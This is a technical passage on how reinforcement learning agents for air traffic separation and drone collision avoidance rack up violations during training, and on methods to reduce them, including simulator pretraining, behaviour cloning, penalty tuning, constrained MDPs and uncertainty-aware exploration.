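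If the agent will keep learning on real aircraft, the record also helps predict the danger. The assessor can check how far performance fell after past updates, how long it took to recover, and how many violations occurred in the meantime. These figures come from simulated traffic, so they are only a starting point.

### How other layers would limit the harm

A violation on a real aircraft might not cause an accident, because other layers of protection could intervene. Yarramreddy and colleagues describe the layers that the FAA and NASA plan for drones. Operators first adjust departure times to avoid conflicts. Separation assurance, the task of the NASA learning agent, starts three minutes before a predicted NMAC. In the last minute, a detect-and-avoid system handles conflicts that separation assurance missed or could not resolve. The final layer is an onboard collision avoidance system.

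If the later layers prevented 99 per cent of the NMACs estimated for the Dallas agents, between 26 and 49 would remain. Two layers that each prevented 90 per cent would have the same effect if they failed independently, but they might not. If the learning agent and the collision avoidance system use the same GPS positions, one error could cause both to fail. To guard against this, ICAO requires that collision avoidance not depend on the components that provide separation.

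Yarramreddy and colleagues note that TCAS and ACAS X were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. A bad update to a learning agent's shared network could put many pairs of aircraft in conflict within a few minutes, and an aircraft that climbed to avoid one neighbour might meet another. Small drones often carry no TCAS at all, although one version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft can also tell them to turn.

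Human controllers can deal with a wider range of situations, and a controller who approves each instruction can stop a bad one before any aircraft follows it. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, partly because people may trust a system too much. The person needs training, a realistic workload and a practical way to override the system. These are harder to provide in the dense drone and air taxi traffic for which researchers are developing these agents.

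## Pretraining in simulation and from existing methods

Before an agent controls real aircraft, its developer can let it make most of its early mistakes in a simulator. Researchers call this pretraining. It usually follows these steps:

1. Build the traffic. The developer chooses routes, aircraft types and arrival times, and varies some of them at random.
2. Train the agent from random weights. Almost all of the early losses of separation happen here.
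3. Freeze the weights.
4. Test the frozen policy on traffic it has not met, and go back to an earlier step if it fails.
5. Transfer the weights to the new setting, where the agent either flies with them as they are or continues learning from them.

Traffic that an agent has not seen before can still be very similar to its training traffic. Brittain and colleagues trained D2MAV-A with 30 aircraft per episode and tested it with 10 to 100, and the share of aircraft that kept their separation stayed constant in each sector. But the aircraft entered at the same intervals as in training, so tests with more aircraft lasted longer without making the sector busier.

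### Starting from another sector's weights

Brittain and colleagues tested transfer on a mixed task, D, in which each episode used the route layout of sector A, B or C, chosen at random. An agent that started from random weights needed 37,172 episodes to converge, while one that started from weights trained in sector C needed 908, about 98 per cent fewer.

This comparison leaves out the 68,912 episodes the pretrained agent took to converge in sector C. With those included, it flew 69,820 episodes, nearly twice as many as the agent trained from scratch. Pretraining may therefore increase the total number of violations, but most of them happen in the simulator, where they are harmless.

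Task D was also an easy test of transfer. About a third of its episodes used the layout of sector C, which the agent had already mastered, and the aircraft type and actions were the same in all three sectors. The agent could take longer to learn a completely new sector. Brittain and colleagues report only one convergence count for each agent, but chance is unlikely to explain a 41-fold difference.

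Pretraining probably prevented a very large number of violations on the new task itself. Under a random policy, about 14.8 aircraft lose separation per episode, averaged over the three sectors. Under the two assumptions used earlier for D2MAV-A, an agent trained from scratch on task D would cause between 71,000 and 275,000 aircraft to lose separation before it converged.

The pretrained agent performed well from the start, apart from a slight early drop that the researchers show only as a curve. Convergence required 150 perfect episodes in a row, so all of the agent's failures before convergence fell within the first 758 episodes, or 22,740 flights. The number of aircraft that lost separation during those episodes would be about 76 if the rate was one in 300, or 758 if it was one in 30.

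In a real sector with 1,000 flights a day, those episodes would take about 23 days. Between 3 and 33 aircraft would lose separation every day, which no air traffic service could accept. The number could be higher than 33 on the worst days, because the published curve is a 150-episode average.

Brittain and colleagues suggest that the drop came from the weights adjusting to the new layouts. The sector C weights may have been poor in sectors A and B from the start, in which case a frozen policy would have failed there too. Or the first updates may have temporarily damaged a policy that was working. A developer could find out which by testing the frozen weights on task D before any further learning. The developer could also run all 908 episodes in a simulator of the new sector, and would then need real aircraft only to correct for the simulator's errors.

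### Choosing the training traffic

The agent trained from scratch on task D converged in about half as many episodes as the agent trained only in sector C, even though task D includes sector C. Brittain and colleagues think the easier layouts prepared the agent for the harder one and the variety kept it from overfitting. The best training traffic may therefore differ from the traffic the agent will control.

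*Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) tested this with simulated drones over a city. The drones cruised in 16 layers, each 50 feet thick, and about 5 per cent of them had to climb or descend through other layers. A Soft Actor-Critic agent controlled only these drones. Its only reward was a penalty for each time step in which a drone it controlled had lost separation by coming within 50 metres of another drone in the same layer.

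The researchers first trained a separate agent at each traffic density and compared each one with a geometric rule based on MVP. The table gives losses of separation per 1,000 climbs or descents after training.

| Drones per square nautical mile | Geometric rule | Agent trained at that density |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.64 | 4.97 |
| 50 | 2.77 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 7.73 | 6.40 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
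| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

The agents did much worse than the rule in light traffic and better in the heaviest, though the trend is uneven. At 200 drones per square mile, the rule still did better.

Groot and colleagues then trained an agent at 2,000 drones per square mile, or about 16,500 drones in a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres. Nobody expects traffic this dense, but at almost every density in the table, this agent lost separation less often than the agent trained at that density. It also did better than the geometric rule, except in the lightest traffic, where the two were about equal.

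An agent trained at only 25 drones per square mile did badly in heavier traffic. It took longer to climb and descend as traffic increased, and the researchers suggest that it had learned to loiter, which works when the layers are almost empty. The agents trained in dense traffic had experienced more losses of separation and more encounters with several drones at once.

These results were all measured after training. Dense traffic helps partly because it makes violations during training more frequent. Groot and colleagues found that returns levelled off after about 20,000 climbs or descents. At the final rates in the table, that many manoeuvres would include about 100 losses of separation at a density of 25 and 490 at a density of 300. The real totals must have been higher, since the agents performed worse early on. An operator could not deliberately create such traffic with real aircraft,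 so this method only works in a simulator.

Training in dense traffic may also have a drawback. When the agent trained at 2,000 drones per square mile lost separation in the lightest traffic, it came closer to the other drone than it did in heavier traffic. Groot and colleagues could not explain this. The cruising drones never reacted to the agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about traffic in which every aircraft is learning.

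Aziz and Wei varied the layout as well as the number of aircraft. Their best network was a small transformer, in which attention also compares the intruders with one another. It had almost no near mid-air collisions (NMACs, here approaches within 500 feet). In 1,000 test episodes, it averaged 678 seconds in loss of separation per episode across four layouts. Because results varied widely around that average, the next table compares the transformer's results in the busiest episodes on each layout with those of a network built only from attention layers.

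| Layout and most aircraft at one time | NMACs, transformer | NMACs, attention only | Seconds in loss of separation, transformer | Seconds in loss of separation, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training layout, 11 or more | 0.000 | 0.337 | 4,060 | 11,727 |
| Three routes merging, 11 or more | 0.002 | 0.014 | 79 | 651 |
| Merge followed by a crossing, 11 or more | 0.000 | 0.023 | 215 | 1,246 |
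| Random routes, 7 or more | 0.009 | 0.018 | 3,626 | 3,525 |

The transformer spent much less time in loss of separation on the three structured layouts, but had no such advantage on random routes, which stood in for unstructured airspace. Its true result on random routes was probably worse than the table shows, because Aziz and Wei let an aircraft leave the simulation early if it had lost separation and could brake to a stop. They allowed this because some random routes would have been impossible to fly unless every aircraft hovered.

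Aziz and Wei did not train the same network on a single fixed layout for comparison, so it is unclear how much the varied training helped. Its effect on violations during training is also unclear, because their training curves show only the return and the randomness of the policy.

### Learning from controllers and geometric rules

A developer can also start with behaviour that already works. Behaviour cloning trains a network on an expert's recorded decisions, adjusting its weights until its output matches the expert's decision in each situation. The network does not control any traffic while it learns, so this stage causes no violations.

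In *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution*, Guleria (2024) recorded how eight air traffic controllers resolved simulated conflicts in a sector of Singapore's airspace. The controllers differed in which way they turned aircraft and by how much. Guleria then trained models to predict which aircraft a controller would turn, when, and onto what heading. With up to 7.5 per cent noise added to the data, the models picked the same aircraft as the controller more than 92.7 per cent of the time. Their average error was less than 5.3 nautical miles for the start of the turn and less than 5.3 degrees for the heading. When controllers later chose between solutions, they preferred the one that matched their own strategy in over 70 per cent of scenarios.

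These figures measure how closely a model agrees with controllers, and a model that agrees closely can still lose separation. After 30 miles, a heading error of 5.3 degrees puts an aircraft 2.8 miles to one side of where the controller would have sent it, which is more than half the en route separation minimum. The error might increase or reduce the separation.

Cloning also works poorly in situations that the expert avoids. Controllers seldom let two aircraft get dangerously close, so recordings of their work contain few examples of how to recover. A cloned policy can still reach such a situation through a series of small errors, and it will have had little training in what to do there.

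Reinforcement learning could then improve the cloned policy. However, PPO also needs a value function, which recorded actions alone do not provide. If the value function is untrained, the first updates could make a good policy worse. A developer could reduce this risk by first training the value function while keeping the policy fixed.

A geometric rule such as MVP could serve as the teacher instead. It can provide answers for millions of simulated encounters, including very close ones that controllers would never allow. A good clone would start with roughly MVP's violation rate, far below that of a random policy, but it would also copy MVP's weaknesses, such as resolving one conflict in a way that creates another.

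### Letting the agent tune MVP

Another option is to have MVP calculate the manoeuvres and let the agent adjust only MVP's settings. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this in 2020, with little improvement during training. *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) gave a new agent better information. The agent observed the distance and relative heading of the four nearest drones, and how soon and how closely each would pass.

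MVP turns the distance the ownship must move into a change in velocity:

change in velocity = distance to move / time to closest approach

Suppose two drones are due to pass 20 metres apart and the minimum is 50 metres, so the ownship must add 30 metres. With 60 seconds left, it must change its velocity by 0.5 metres per second, but with 10 seconds left, it must change it by 3 metres per second. A longer look-ahead time therefore allows gentler manoeuvres, but it also brings in more intruders. MVP adds together the velocity changes for each intruder, and the combined manoeuvre may suit none of them very well.

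For each conflict, the agent chose a look-ahead time of up to 600 seconds and decided whether MVP could change heading, speed and, in one version, altitude. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it in 20-minute episodes with about 576 drones in the air at once. They compared it with ordinary MVP, which used every available type of manoeuvre and a fixed look-ahead of 300 seconds, the best value they had found for the training traffic.

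After training, the hybrid had fewer losses of separation than ordinary MVP in light, medium and heavy traffic, although it trained only in medium traffic. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the researchers tested only three scenarios at each density and show the results only as graphs. The remaining losses were slightly more severe on average, perhaps because the hybrid had prevented the mildest ones. The hybrid also caused more conflicts and longer flights.

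When the agent could change only heading and speed, it chose an average look-ahead of 426 seconds. When it could also change altitude, it did so in about half of its manoeuvres, with an average look-ahead of 137 seconds. Putting the average values into ordinary MVP did not help, so the benefit seems to come from adapting the settings to each conflict.

Ribeiro and colleagues also plotted losses of separation during training. Without conflict resolution, a training episode had about 600 losses. The hybrid's losses levelled off after about 90 episodes. If it had prevented none before then, there would have been about 54,000 losses over those episodes. The real number was probably much lower, since MVP calculated the manoeuvres even when the agent's choices were poor.

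However, MVP did not make the early training safe, because the agent could choose a look-ahead of zero or switch off every type of manoeuvre. An untrained agent that switched heading and speed on or off at random would leave both off in a quarter of its decisions, and MVP would then do nothing.

Different initial outputs could prevent much of this. The agent's outputs ranged from −1 to 1, and an output of 0 reproduced ordinary MVP exactly, with a look-ahead of 300 seconds and each type of manoeuvre switched on. If a developer set the network's initial outputs slightly above 0, the agent would begin with almost the same violation rate as ordinary MVP, apart from the effects of exploration. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this.

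### Where simulators differ from real traffic

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that their long look-ahead times would not suit traffic whose future path is uncertain. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 4.3 kilometres in 426 seconds. If its heading is 5 degrees off, it ends up about 370 metres from the position MVP projected, more than seven times the minimum separation.

Most of the simulators described so far leave out errors of this kind. Aziz and Wei, for example, assume that every aircraft reports its position accurately and without communication errors, an assumption that would not hold if satellite navigation were degraded. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning agents often rely on perfect information and unrestricted manoeuvres, and that researchers often have to simplify the environment to get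 several agents to converge.

Wind and pilot delay can use up a safety margin quickly. In the earlier crossing example, an airliner that slowed by 30 knots needed about eight minutes to gain 3 miles of separation. If the headwind on one aircraft differed from the forecast by 20 knots, its predicted position would be off by 2.7 miles after those eight minutes. If two airliners approach head-on at a combined 900 knots and a pilot takes 20 seconds to respond, the gap between them shrinks by 5 miles in that time, which is the entire en route minimum.

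An agent can adapt to variation only if its training includes some. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a simulator without randomness, an agent may learn the exact paths that aircraft follow and then do badly in real traffic. If wind, delay and climb rate vary between episodes, the agent has to leave enough room between aircraft to allow for all three. The developer still has to choose realistic ranges, since overly wide ones could make the agent needlessly cautious.

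Random variation does not correct a mistake in the simulator's physics. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained policies to steer an aircraft towards a target, and one of them reached stationary virtual targets in real flight. The training simulator had mixed up two frames of reference, which added a false force whenever the aircraft turned. Performance in the corrected simulator was lower than the training curve had suggested. The curve could not have revealed the error because it came from the faulty simulator.

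### The Cessna Caravan demonstration

In 2021, Boeing flew a simulator-trained avoidance policy on a full-size aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 208 Caravan. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) report training the policy with PPO in a simple two-dimensional simulator with one intruder, which did not react. The policy had to avoid the intruder and return to the original route.

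They made the simulated aircraft less agile than the real one to deal with the gap between simulator and aircraft. It could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, while the Caravan could turn at 5. At 100 metres per second, this gives a turning radius of about 1.9 kilometres in the simulator and 1.1 kilometres in reality, so the Caravan could fly any turn the policy had learned to make.

The researchers also used the policy to plan a path rather than control the aircraft directly, because direct control was unreliable and caused oscillations. They ran the policy in the simple simulator for up to 400 seconds of flight and converted the resulting path into waypoints 20 seconds apart. The aircraft's existing controller followed the waypoints and corrected for differences between the simulated and actual motion. Calculating a path took less than 60 milliseconds, and a separate monitor could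 trigger a new calculation if the errors grew too large.

Training took about a million episodes, or three years of simulated flying. Most episodes probably began with a conflict, since the researchers started both aircraft flying towards the same point. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters after training, the policy avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98 per cent of the time. If it also failed in at least 2 per cent of its training episodes, it failed about 20,000 times or more before it flew on the Caravan.

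Most failures after training began with the intruder so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate too high for the policy to work alone and called for an additional safety layer. They left the flight data to a separate paper. The demonstration showed that a frozen policy from a simple simulator can guide a real aircraft through its normal controller, but it does not provide a real-world violation rate. Because the policy did not learn in flight, the demonstration also can't be used to estimate the violations that further training on real aircraft would cause.

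### Project Bluebird's digital twin

Project Bluebird takes the opposite approach and tries to make the simulator much more realistic. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. They have built a digital twin of the en route airspace around London, meaning a simulator based on data from that airspace. It covers 32 sectors and draws on records of more than 20 million flights.

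According to Pepper and colleagues, the twin includes several of the missing uncertainties. An agent can look up the forecast wind, but a separate wind that it cannot see moves the aircraft. A simulated pilot carries out instructions after a delay, and researchers can make the pilot misunderstand them. Aircraft of the same type also climb and descend differently from one another, as in the historical data.

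The team compared the twin's predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real traffic from July 2019. The average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in descent rate, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for a standard industry model. Even the twin's error in descent rate, if it persisted, would put an aircraft 1,000 feet from its predicted height in less than two minutes, and 1,000 feet is the minimum vertical separation at most cruising levels. The twin's errors are for its single most likely prediction. An agent in training encounters a range of possible descents, so it can learn to allow for some of the error.

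Realistic simulation makes training slower. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real time, so one copy of the twin would need about 22 days to simulate the three years of flying used to train the Cessna policy.

The project assesses agents much like trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests based on a certified training course, in which expert human instructors helped to judge the results. A rules-based agent was unsatisfactory in all four areas of competence in January 2025, but satisfactory in three by August. The team has also developed reinforcement learning agents in the twin, but these two rounds tested only rules-based and optimisation-based agents. The results therefore give no evidence about how well a reinforcement learning policy would transfer from the twin to real traffic.

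Kent and colleagues also use the twin to check decisions. Their rules-based planner, Agent Mallard, simulates each plan before issuing instructions, checking for losses of separation under different winds, with slow pilot responses, and with radio contact lost for 15 minutes. In early tests it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. A learning agent's instructions could go through the same check, but a mistake in the twin could then affect both the agent's training and the check.

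In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, which include training agents. They did not yet claim to have shown this. The project was still developing a live data feed and planned a live trial in which agents would shadow a real sector.

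## Penalties, constraints and cautious exploration

Pretraining moves an agent's early violations into a simulator but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. Other methods try to reduce violations by changing the reward or how the agent explores. The simplest is a larger penalty for coming too close to another aircraft.

### Setting the penalty

The AAM-Gym reward penalises one step inside the 150-metre NMAC radius as heavily as 1,000 speed changes. It penalises a step just outside the radius almost as heavily, so moving from 151 metres to 149 metres adds only about 0.045 to the penalty, the equivalent of 45 speed changes. Most of the penalty comes from the time an aircraft spends within 3,000 metres of another.

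This can make a near mid-air collision (NMAC) worth accepting. The table compares the separation penalties for three choices available to an aircraft 1,300 metres behind a slower one at the same altitude. It ignores discounting and the small penalties for time and speed changes.

| Choice | Steps within 3,000 m | Closest distance | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop back by 300 m per step | 6 | 1,300 m | 2.31 |
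| Overtake, gaining 300 m per step | 15 | 100 m | 9.33 |
| Follow at 1,300 m for 16 steps | 16 | 1,300 m | 9.76 |

Dropping back is best, but traffic behind may prevent it. If so, overtaking with a near mid-air collision (NMAC) gives a smaller total penalty than following for 16 steps. The NMAC adds only 0.03 to that total, because without the NMAC threshold the penalty at 100 metres would still be 0.97. If the penalty for a step inside the NMAC radius were 10 instead of 1, the total for overtaking would be 18.33, and following for up to 30 steps would give a smaller total.

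A larger penalty changes which policy is best but does little to speed up learning. If the penalty is ten times as large, the average difference in return between a dangerous action and a safe one is also ten times as large, but so is the random variation that hides it. The agent therefore needs about as many violations as before to tell the two actions apart.

A larger penalty for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) makes it harder for an agent to learn to fly efficiently. Suppose 1 per cent of flights end in an NMAC and two actions are equally safe, but one leads to an extra speed change. With a penalty of 1, the agent has to try each action about 79,000 times before the difference in reward reaches two standard errors. With a penalty of 10, it has to try each about 7.9 million times. In AAM-Gym, Brittain and colleagues saw rewards rise steeply at first as the agents learned separation, then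 slowly as they learned to avoid delays and unnecessary speed changes.

### Too much caution

In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested different penalties on a Double DQN agent that could turn, climb and descend to avoid one intruder. They fixed the penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at 1 and varied the penalties for issuing an alert, reversing a manoeuvre and ending an alert. The best combination lowered the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.0007, so one NMAC was penalised as heavily as about 1,430 alerts instead of 100. The table compares the results with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large uncrewed aircraft.

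| System | Probability of an NMAC | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, original penalties | 0.0062 | 0.160 | 0.0187 |
| Agent, tuned penalties | 0.0024 | 0.216 | 0.0047 |
| ACAS Xu | 0.0010 | 0.195 | 0.0029 |

Tuning cut the agent's near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by 61 per cent and increased its alerts by 35 per cent, but the agent still had more than twice as many NMACs as ACAS Xu. Without avoidance, half of the test encounters would have ended in an NMAC, yet each system alerted about a fifth of the time, so the probabilities are presumably weighted towards ordinary encounters.

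Many of the agents learned to alert in almost every encounter. Cone and colleagues suspect that the training traffic made them too cautious, since about 40 per cent of its encounters led to an NMAC if the agent did nothing. Chance also affected how often agents alerted, as three trained with identical penalties had alert rates of 19, 32 and 92 per cent.

Searching for good penalties also multiplies training violations. Cone and colleagues tried 147 combinations and trained three agents from scratch for each, for a total of 441. Carvell and colleagues found their reward weights by testing a range of configurations. Such a search is acceptable in a simulator, but nobody could do it with real aircraft.

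In dense traffic, too much caution can itself be dangerous. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) simulated drones in a square of airspace 10 kilometres across, and counted a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when two came within 150 metres of each other. One system used dynamic programming and always guarded against the most threatening intruder. With 40 take-offs per square kilometre per hour, it reduced NMACs from 58 to 8 per 1,000 flight hours, but made flights three times as long.

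With 60 take-offs, flights under this system were 7.7 times as long as the direct route. There were 92 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, compared with 86 when the drones did not avoid each other. That difference is within the margin of error, but because the flights were longer, there were about eight times as many NMACs per trip, assuming equal speeds. The researchers then used DQN to learn a correction to the system, with a reward that included progress towards the destination. The best corrected version had 17 NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, and its flights were 1.6 times as long as the direct route.

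### Why simple traffic is easier

A well-chosen penalty may work much better in simple traffic. Suppose an agent trains only on encounters between two aircraft, and its reward gives feedback throughout each encounter instead of only when it fails. Two aircraft can meet in far fewer ways than three, so the agent can practise most kinds of encounter many times. It can also turn away without running into a third aircraft. If its developer counts only collisions, which are much rarer than losses of separation, even a poor policy may cause few during training.

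If such an agent completed 1,000 test encounters without a collision, the rule of three would exclude only collision rates above about 0.3 per cent. The result would also be weak evidence about training in busy airspace.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A single reward becomes harder to balance as goals are added. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained simulated air taxis over Austin, Texas, to choose between five altitudes, using a reward that combined separation, noise and energy use. By their noise formula, an air taxi passing directly overhead is about 6.6 decibels quieter at 3,000 feet than at 1,000 feet. But each extra 500 feet adds about 5 per cent to the energy used, and if every aircraft climbs to the quietest level, they lose their vertical separation. Murthy and colleagues gave separation the highest priority and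 left the balance between noise and energy to local policy. With a combined reward, a city that raised the weight on noise might also get more losses of separation.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety out of the sum. It has a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for every loss of separation. The agent has to solve this problem:

maximise J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward per episode under policy π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The developer chooses a limit with a clear meaning, such as 0.1 losses of separation per episode, instead of guessing how many speed changes should count as much as one loss of separation.

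According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for self-driving cars, the most common way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method. It turns the constraint back into a penalty, but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The agent maximises

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

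new λ = λ + η × (J_c(π) − d), or 0 if that is negative

Here η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Take a limit of 0.1 losses of separation per episode, an η of 0.5 and a current λ of 1.9. In a situation that arises 48 times per episode, the policy holds its speed, and there are 0.5 losses per episode. Slowing down would cost 0.02 in reward each time and lower the probability of a loss by 0.01. At the current price, that reduction is worth 1.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so holding speed is still better. The update then gives

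new λ = 1.9 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.1

The same reduction is now worth 0.021, so slowing down becomes the better choice, and losses fall to 0.02 per episode.

### Why the limit holds only on average

The table continues this example, assuming that the policy adapts fully to each new price before the next update.

| Round | λ | Policy | Losses per episode | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
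| 1 | 1.90 | Hold speed | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 2.10 | Slow down | 0.02 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 2.06 | Slow down | 0.02 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 2.02 | Slow down | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 1.98 | Hold speed | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| 6 to 10 | 2.18 to 2.02 | Slow down | 0.02 | 1.98 at the end |
| 11 | 1.98 | Hold speed | 0.50 | 2.18 |

From round 5 onwards, every sixth policy has five times the permitted number of losses. The average over a cycle is (0.5 + 5 × 0.02) / 6 = 0.1, so the training run as a whole meets the limit. A policy that slowed down in five cases out of six would always meet it, but the updates keep switching between the two extremes.

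Real training can swing more widely because the policy takes time to adapt. The penalty keeps rising while the policy is still learning to slow down. By the time losses of separation fall below the limit, the penalty may be far too high, and the agent becomes much too cautious until the penalty drops again.

The limit gives even less protection early in training. If λ starts at zero, the first policy receives no penalty for losing separation. Under a random policy, between 12 and 20 aircraft per episode lost separation in the D2MAV-A sectors, more than 100 times the limit in this example. λ would rise quickly, but the agent would still have to learn which actions prevent losses of separation. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual deep learning methods for constrained problems do not ensure safety during learning.

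Even a policy that has settled within the limit may be unsafe in particular traffic. If it always loses separation in a layout that makes up 1 per cent of episodes, and never elsewhere, it averages only 0.01 losses per episode. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between reinforcement learning, which minimises expected cost, and safe control, which tries to keep the system safe for as many starting conditions as possible.

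Training only on the worst conditions does not solve the problem, because no policy can make some of them safe. An example from So and colleagues is a car that starts too fast in a snowstorm. If an adversary always picks that case, every policy fails equally and the agent learns nothing. Their method estimates which conditions are solvable, which is difficult because one success proves that a condition is solvable, but a failure may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method then concentrates training on conditions the agent has not yet solved or may have forgotten how to solve. In difficult simulated control tasks, its policies were safe from over 50 per cent more starting conditions than the policies of the best earlier method.

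### Reducing the oscillation

Several recent methods try to steady the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The ordinary update responds late because it only accumulates past errors. The new method also estimates the disturbances that push the cost away from its limit and compensates for them. It reduced oscillation in simulated tasks, and its developers left tests on real robots for later work.

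*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) aims to make the final policy meet the limit, not just the average of the policies produced during training. On three simulated control tasks, one version of the method stayed closer to the limit and oscillated less than two standard methods. The researchers also found that several existing Lagrangian programs rely on heavily tuned adjustments with no theoretical support. A developer who copies a published algorithm might therefore get safety results that differ from the paper's.

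A single multiplier also weights violations equally in every state, although a loss of separation may be much easier to prevent in some situations than in others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. Earlier multiplier networks made the oscillation worse, so the new method trains the network towards calculated target values and adds a term that responds immediately to violations. Its convergence proof covers the policies that training eventually approaches, so it does not rule out violations during training.

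The choice of cost affects what the limit means. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) trained a drone to avoid obstacles with a Lagrangian form of PPO and this cost:

cost = 1 for a collision + w × (safe distance − actual distance) / safe distance

The second term applies only inside the safe distance. With a safe distance of 2 metres and a w of 1, a step at 1.5 metres counts as 0.25 towards the limit. The agent therefore gets a warning before it hits anything, but the limit no longer applies to collisions alone. A collision counts as about 2, because the distance is close to zero and the second term adds another 1. Eight steps at 1.5 metres use up about as much of the limit as one collision.

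### A limit of zero

Setting d to zero forbids all violations, because the cost is never negative and its expected value can be zero only if violations have zero probability. No policy can meet this limit if some traffic leaves no way to avoid a loss of separation, as Brittain and colleagues suspected for aircraft that could only change speed. The expected cost then stays above zero, and the multiplier keeps growing until safety outweighs all other objectives. At that point, the agent may delay flights indefinitely for tiny reductions in risk.

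Even when a perfectly safe policy exists, the Lagrangian method finds it by letting the agent violate the constraints and increasing the penalty for violations. To avoid violations from the first episode, an agent needs to start with a safe policy and be able to tell whether a new policy is safe before trying it. This requires an estimate of the agent's uncertainty.

### Slowing down when uncertain

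An agent can measure its uncertainty by training several networks on different random samples of its experience. The networks' predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used this disagreement to make a small quadrotor fly slowly in unfamiliar places.

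Their networks looked at a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and each produced a score for the danger of a collision. The quadrotor then calculated a cautious estimate:

probability of collision = L(average score + k × standard deviation of the scores)

L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and k sets the level of caution. With an average score of −3 and no disagreement, the estimate is about 5 per cent. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and k is 2, it rises to 73 per cent. The quadrotor multiplied this probability by a penalty proportional to the square of its speed, so the penalty for a collision at 1.6 metres per second was 16 times that for one at 0.4. In an unfamiliar place it could reduce the expected penalty by slowing down, and any collision there would be gentle.

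In the real experiments, a Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Each experiment began with six demonstrations by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The quadrotor then made about 100 flights in five rounds, and the researchers retrained the networks after each round. They ran the experiment five times with k = 2 and five times with k = 0, which ignores uncertainty. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision.

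With k = 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions during training, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach its target speed and still performed worse at the end. Kahn and colleagues suggest this happened because the method does not actively look for better ways to fly, so it can get stuck with a poor one, and because the networks may have overestimated their uncertainty.

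The benefit was smaller for a radio-controlled car that the researchers allowed to crash at full speed. With the uncertainty estimate, the car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and reached similar speeds. The researchers ran only two experiments per setting, so the benefit could be due to chance.

The researchers used a simulated quadrotor to test whether general caution would have worked as well. Raising the collision penalty while ignoring uncertainty did not make training safer. This is probably because the agent multiplies the penalty by its estimated probability of a collision, so even a very large penalty has little effect where the networks wrongly predict almost no risk. Adding the same amount of caution everywhere helped only at the highest setting, which also made the quadrotor perform much worse.

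Airliners cannot collide safely at low speed, and they cannot fly at walking pace until the agent becomes confident. One possible substitute is to keep two real aircraft at different altitudes while the agent treats them as if they were at the same altitude. The agent could then let them lose horizontal separation without endangering them. But this would need a second system to guarantee the altitude difference, and it would not teach the agent how to climb or descend out of a real conflict.

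### ActSafe

ActSafe uses uncertainty to decide which policies an agent may try at all. It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with the possible error of each prediction. As and colleagues prove that it stays within a cost limit in every episode with high probability, under these assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the limit.
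- Small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in the next state and in the cost.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution of known size.
- The true behaviour of the system lies within the model's error bounds, again with high probability.

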